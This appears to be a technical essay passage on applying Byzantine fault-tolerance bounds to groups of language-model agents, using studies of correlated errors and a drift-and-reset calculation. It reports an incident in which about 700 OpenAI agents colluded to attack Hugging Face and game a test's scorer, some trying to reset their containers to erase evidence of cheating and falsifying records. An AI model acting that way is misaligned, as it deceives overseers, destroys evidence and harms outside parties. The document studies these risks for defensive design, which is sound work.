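
The model's guarantees rest on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Compromised agent | Drifting agent |
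|---|---|---|
| A node is either faulty or not | Mostly holds | Fails, because drift is a matter of degree |
| At most f nodes are faulty at once | Plausible if every break-in takes separate work | Has no basis if the agents share a model or an update |
| The fault leaves when operators restore the node | Holds if the attacker cannot reach the recovery image or the saved data | Holds for drift within a session, fails for drift in the image itself |
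| Operators know the correct program | Holds for weights and instructions | Often fails, because learning and drift change the same files |
| Correct nodes give the same answer | Fails unless the agents' output is deterministic | Fails for the same reason |

### Where the assumptions hold and fail

The argument for 3f + 1 assumes that each node is either correct or faulty. An agent under an attacker's control is clearly faulty, even while a planted instruction lies dormant. An agent that gets 5 percent of its answers wrong is harder to classify. Suppose ten agents, enough to tolerate three faults, each make mistakes at that rate independently. If every unreliable agent counts as faulty, all ten are faulty and the model guarantees nothing. But four or more of them will be wrong on the same question only about once in 1,000 questions.

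Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, whether it is hostile or just mistaken. They call the mistaken ones temporary Byzantine agents, because further discussion may correct them. Almost every language model is Byzantine at some point by this definition, so f has to count only the agents that answer a given question wrongly, not every agent that is ever wrong.

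Chu is only partly right to object that the classical theory assumes a fixed, known number of faulty agents, whereas the actual number changes as infections spread. The theory needs only an upper limit on that number, and mobile models let the set of faulty nodes change in every round. But in these models, an attacker who already holds f nodes must leave one before taking another. Worms and drift are not limited in this way, since one agent can become infected or drift without another recovering.

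Restoring an agent permanently removes a change only if the agent does not reload it afterwards. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents tried to trigger a reset of their own containers to erase evidence of cheating. METR explains that a reset would have returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the shared board, where the agent could have found its old plans.

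Operators can keep an agent's approved weights and instructions in tamper-proof memory, as the mobile models require for a node's code, but the weights and instructions don't fully determine what the agent should do. Suppose an invoice agent stops asking for approval of small payments. It may have drifted, or it may have learned that its users don't want to be asked. Restoring the original copy reverses the change either way.

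Finally, a result that differs from the others is evidence of a fault in the payment service, but two healthy language-model agents can disagree because they usually generate text partly at random. Agents can instead vote on a single proposed answer, but a healthy agent may reject a good proposal. Matching replies are also weaker evidence of a correct answer than in the payment service, because if f + 1 agents agree, at least one of them is honest, but an honest agent can still be wrong.

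### For and against assuming the worst

Despite these mismatches, the worst-case model is useful because it does not require a theory of drift, and researchers do not have a settled one. A protocol that tolerates f Byzantine nodes also tolerates f drifting agents, whatever made them drift. The other agents often cannot tell why a peer is faulty. Lee and colleagues assume that a reliable agent cannot distinguish a mistaken peer from a hostile one.

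One objection to the model is that treating every small deviation as malice requires more agents. Seven agents can withstand three wrong answers if a reliable program collects the answers and takes the majority. The classical Byzantine bound requires ten agents for three faults. If the faults move between agents, exact agreement takes 13 agents when cured agents can detect their cured state and 16 when they cannot.

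*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crash faults and uses 2f + 1 agents, the fewest of the options. The comparison is loose because a crashed node sends nothing, while a mistaken agent sends a wrong answer. Still, 2f + 1 agents are enough if the vote counter is reliable and at most f answers are wrong.

The other objection is that nobody has a basis for choosing f when the agents share a model. This is more serious because it undermines both options. Adding agents lets a group tolerate more faults, but if one cause affects all of them, the number of faults rises too.

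### Experiments with groups of agents

Some experiments seem to show that the classical bound is far too strict for language models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that seven agents still reached correct answers when six of them were malicious. Their method gives more weight to more confident agents.

However, the "malicious" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. Even so, in one mathematics test 70 percent of the agents' first answers were correct, although six of the seven agents counted as malicious. The experiment is weak evidence about attackers, but it supports the objection about cost, because a group may tolerate many more agents that make honest mistakes than agents that are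 hostile.

Lee and colleagues tested the same method with four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always claimed complete confidence. When all seven could communicate, the agents' average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69 percent before the discussion to 14.3 percent after it. On mathematics problems it fell from 52.7 to 42.3 percent. A group of seven can withstand two Byzantine nodes under the classical bound, so the weighting lacked protection that an ordinary protocol offers.

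In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the others' answers, ignores up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer. Accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 69.5 percent. The test used only 30 of these questions, all with a definite right answer. The method also depends on agents recognizing each other's mistakes, which is harder if they make the same ones.

Groups of AI agents can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. *Can AI Agents Agree?* reports 600 runs in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 honest agents had to settle on one of their initial numbers. They succeeded in 41.6 percent of runs. The larger of the two models tested had a success rate of 67.4 percent, and the smaller 15.8 percent. Telling the larger model's agents that hostile peers might exist lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. Most failures were timeouts rather than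 agreement on a wrong value, so the groups lost liveness more often than safety. Timeouts were also the most common failure when some agents were hostile, but those agents were weaker than Byzantine nodes because they had to send the same message to everyone.

Anand and Pappas also found that, even without hostile agents, their 15 honest agents agreed in only 60 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the settings. When hostile agents were present, more rounds did not reliably help. When their filter discarded six proposals at each end, more than necessary, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with zero, two or four hostile agents.

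Operators therefore need only a cautious upper limit on the number of hostile agents to set such a filter, at least if those agents propose extreme values. The result also suggests letting the agents supply values while conventional software runs the protocol.

The faults in all these experiments were present from the start. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, created faulty agents by inserting advertisements into normal answers and changing numbers at random. Such tests measure how well a group copes with faulty members, but not how many members will become faulty over a month of service.

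### How often models make the same mistakes

The best evidence about the limit f comes from studies of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

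Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may occur because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, but matching wrong answers affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

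Agents that check each other's work have the same problem. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

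#### What thirty answers are worth

A standard formula, given in *Odds Law* (2026), converts correlation into an effective number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between two voters' errors. However large n becomes, n_eff never exceeds 1/γ.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that thirty rough numerical estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent estimates. A model's repeated estimates for a question scatter independently around its usual estimate, so averaging them removes the scatter but leaves the error in the usual estimate. The correlation between estimates from different models was 0.591, so thirty of those were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent estimates.

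Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found similar dependence in yes-or-no judgements. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. When they asked the same model again, its errors were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. Between open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. In their simplest model, the error of an unlimited majority vote is

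Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one agent, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.6, even an infinite number of agents is wrong about 14 percent of the time. A single agent is wrong 20 percent of the time.

Correlation does not always impose such a floor. *Odds Law* proves that a large majority still converges on the truth if the shared cause never makes a typical agent wrong more than half the time, so the danger lies in questions that most agents get wrong.

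Using different models also helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which the gain from combining models was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors were independent.

These studies show that having separate agents, even from separate vendors, is a weak reason to assume independence. They all measure mistakes at one point in time, though, so they do not prove that agents drift together.

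### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In the OpenAI incident, which happened outside a benchmark, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A group of 1,200 nodes can withstand at most 399 Byzantine ones, so any protocol that relied on a vote among these agents would have lost its guarantee.

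The result depends on which agents belong to the group. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. If there were 20,000, the 700 were 3.5 percent, well below a third. The 1,200 were not a random sample, because many had already been trying to cheat. But OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, so if using the board at all counts as a fault, every agent on it was faulty.

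How the agents came to join the attack is stronger evidence against a fixed f than the percentage that joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. They shared a source of information and an interest in deceiving the test's scoring program. Most of the activity came from one internal model, and METR attributes only about 5 percent to the other model it names, GPT-5.6 Sol. Operators who tested the agents in isolation would have had little idea how many would act together once they could communicate.

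The incident also counts against treating drift as a series of innocent mistakes. No outside attacker directed these agents, yet they coordinated an attack and some falsified their own records. The worst-case model correctly allows for such behavior by faulty agents, but it gives no way to predict how many agents will behave this way.

Removing agents may have helped. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR attributes the fall partly to the attack's failure to produce useful information about the scorer, so it is unclear how much removal alone contributed.

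### A calculation with ten drifting agents

If operators can measure the rate of drift, they can calculate how many agents are likely to be out of specification instead of assuming a fixed limit.

Ten agents drift independently at a rate of r = 2 percent a day, and a drifted agent stays out of specification until its next reset. Operators reset each agent every T days, at times unrelated to the other agents' resets. An agent is still within specification u days after its reset with probability e^(−ru). At a random moment, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T. Averaging over that range gives the expected share out of specification:

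1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

For T = 30, rT is 0.6 and the share is about 25 percent. For T = 7, rT is 0.14 and the share is about 7 percent. Ten agents can withstand three Byzantine faults, so the group exceeds its limit when four or more are out of specification. By the binomial formula, the chance of this at a random moment falls from about 22 percent with monthly resets to 0.3 percent with weekly ones, or from roughly 80 days a year to 27 hours a year. The chance falls much faster than the share because at least four agents have to be out of specification at the same time.

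Agents might also drift together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all agents have the same outcome with probability ρ and otherwise behave independently. If p is the share of agents out of specification and B is the binomial chance that four or more are, the chance of four or more under this model is ρp + (1 − ρ)B. The table uses ρ = 0.1.

In a different case, all ten agents receive one shared update, which has a 2 percent chance of putting them all out of specification. The recovery image contains the same update, so resets do not remove the fault.

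| | Reset every 30 days | Reset every 7 days | Reset every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share out of specification, independent drift | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Chance of four or more, independent drift | 22% | 0.3% | 0.0002% |
| Chance of four or more, ρ = 0.1 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of four or more, 2% risk of a faulty update | 24% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Chance of four or more, update known to be faulty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

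A little correlation between agents' drift triples the risk of exceeding the limit with weekly resets, but it hardly matters with monthly resets, because independent drift already exceeds the limit so often. Resets still help when drift is correlated, because they remove shared drift too.

Resets do not help against the faulty update because each one installs it again. The risk therefore never falls below 2 percent, and once the update is faulty, all ten agents stay out of specification at any value of T. Operators would have to return to an older version, so they must have kept one and must notice that the new one is worse. Releasing the update to three agents first would keep the number it affects within the limit of three, though ordinary drift among the other seven could still push the total above that limit.

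### Other ways to model drift

Four alternatives replace parts of the worst-case model.

| Approach | What operators would need to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-fault counts | How many drifted agents send conflicting, uniform or recognizably bad answers | Still needs a limit on each kind |
| Trimmed averaging | The spread of healthy answers and an upper limit on bad ones | Works only for numbers and misses shared shifts |
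| Probabilistic fault rates | The drift rate, how it changes over time, and the correlation between agents | Past rates may not predict an attack or a new update |
| Monitoring against a fixed reference | Normal variation on a protected set of test cases | Misses behaviour that the test cases do not trigger |

**Mixed-fault bounds** require fewer agents to tolerate a mild fault than a severe one. Under the bound n > 3a + 2s + b, ten agents can withstand three that send conflicting values, or four that send everyone the same wrong value plus one that is silent. A drifting agent counts as sending the same wrong value only if all its peers receive the same answer. If it generates a new answer for each peer, random variation alone can make the answers conflict. Ordinary software can prevent this by sending one stored answer to every peer, as long as an attacker cannot change that software.

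Trimmed averaging suits judgements such as prices, risk scores and delivery times. Suppose seven healthy agents estimate a repair at 970, 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 dollars, while three drifted agents estimate 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500. The plain average is 1,120 dollars. After removing the three lowest and three highest values, it is 1,015. Bonomi and colleagues showed that trimming also works when the faults move, given enough nodes. But if an update adds 200 dollars to all ten estimates, the trimmed average also rises by 200, and the update creates no new outliers to reveal the error.

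**Probabilistic fault rates** express the risk directly, as in the calculation with ten agents. Li and Hai show that operators can estimate the correlation between agents and use it to predict the losses from different voting rules. They fitted their model to half of their test items, and its predictions for the other half accounted for 97 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 84 percent for a model that assumed independent errors.

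They then used the predictions to choose how many votes a committee should require, giving more weight to the worse kind of mistake. This reduced the average loss by about 16 percent compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of the reduction came from weighting the mistakes, and the rest from modelling the correlation. Both halves of the data came from the same tests and models, so the estimates may not hold after an update. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

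Operators would also need to measure the same deployed agents repeatedly to learn whether a drift rate of 2 percent a day is realistic, whether the rate rises as memories accumulate, and how often several agents drift in the same week.

**Monitoring against a fixed reference** can detect the shared update that the other methods miss. Operators run each agent on a protected set of test cases at regular intervals and compare its behaviour with results they approved before deployment. If the update changes all ten agents in the same way, they still match one another but no longer match the reference. The operators first have to run the approved version many times to measure its normal variation, so that they don't mistake it for drift.

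If a harmful behaviour appears in one request out of 100, a tester needs 299 independent requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A planted instruction that responds only to one supplier's name may never appear in the tests. The reference also becomes outdated as the agent's task changes, and whoever updates it has to decide which changes count as drift.
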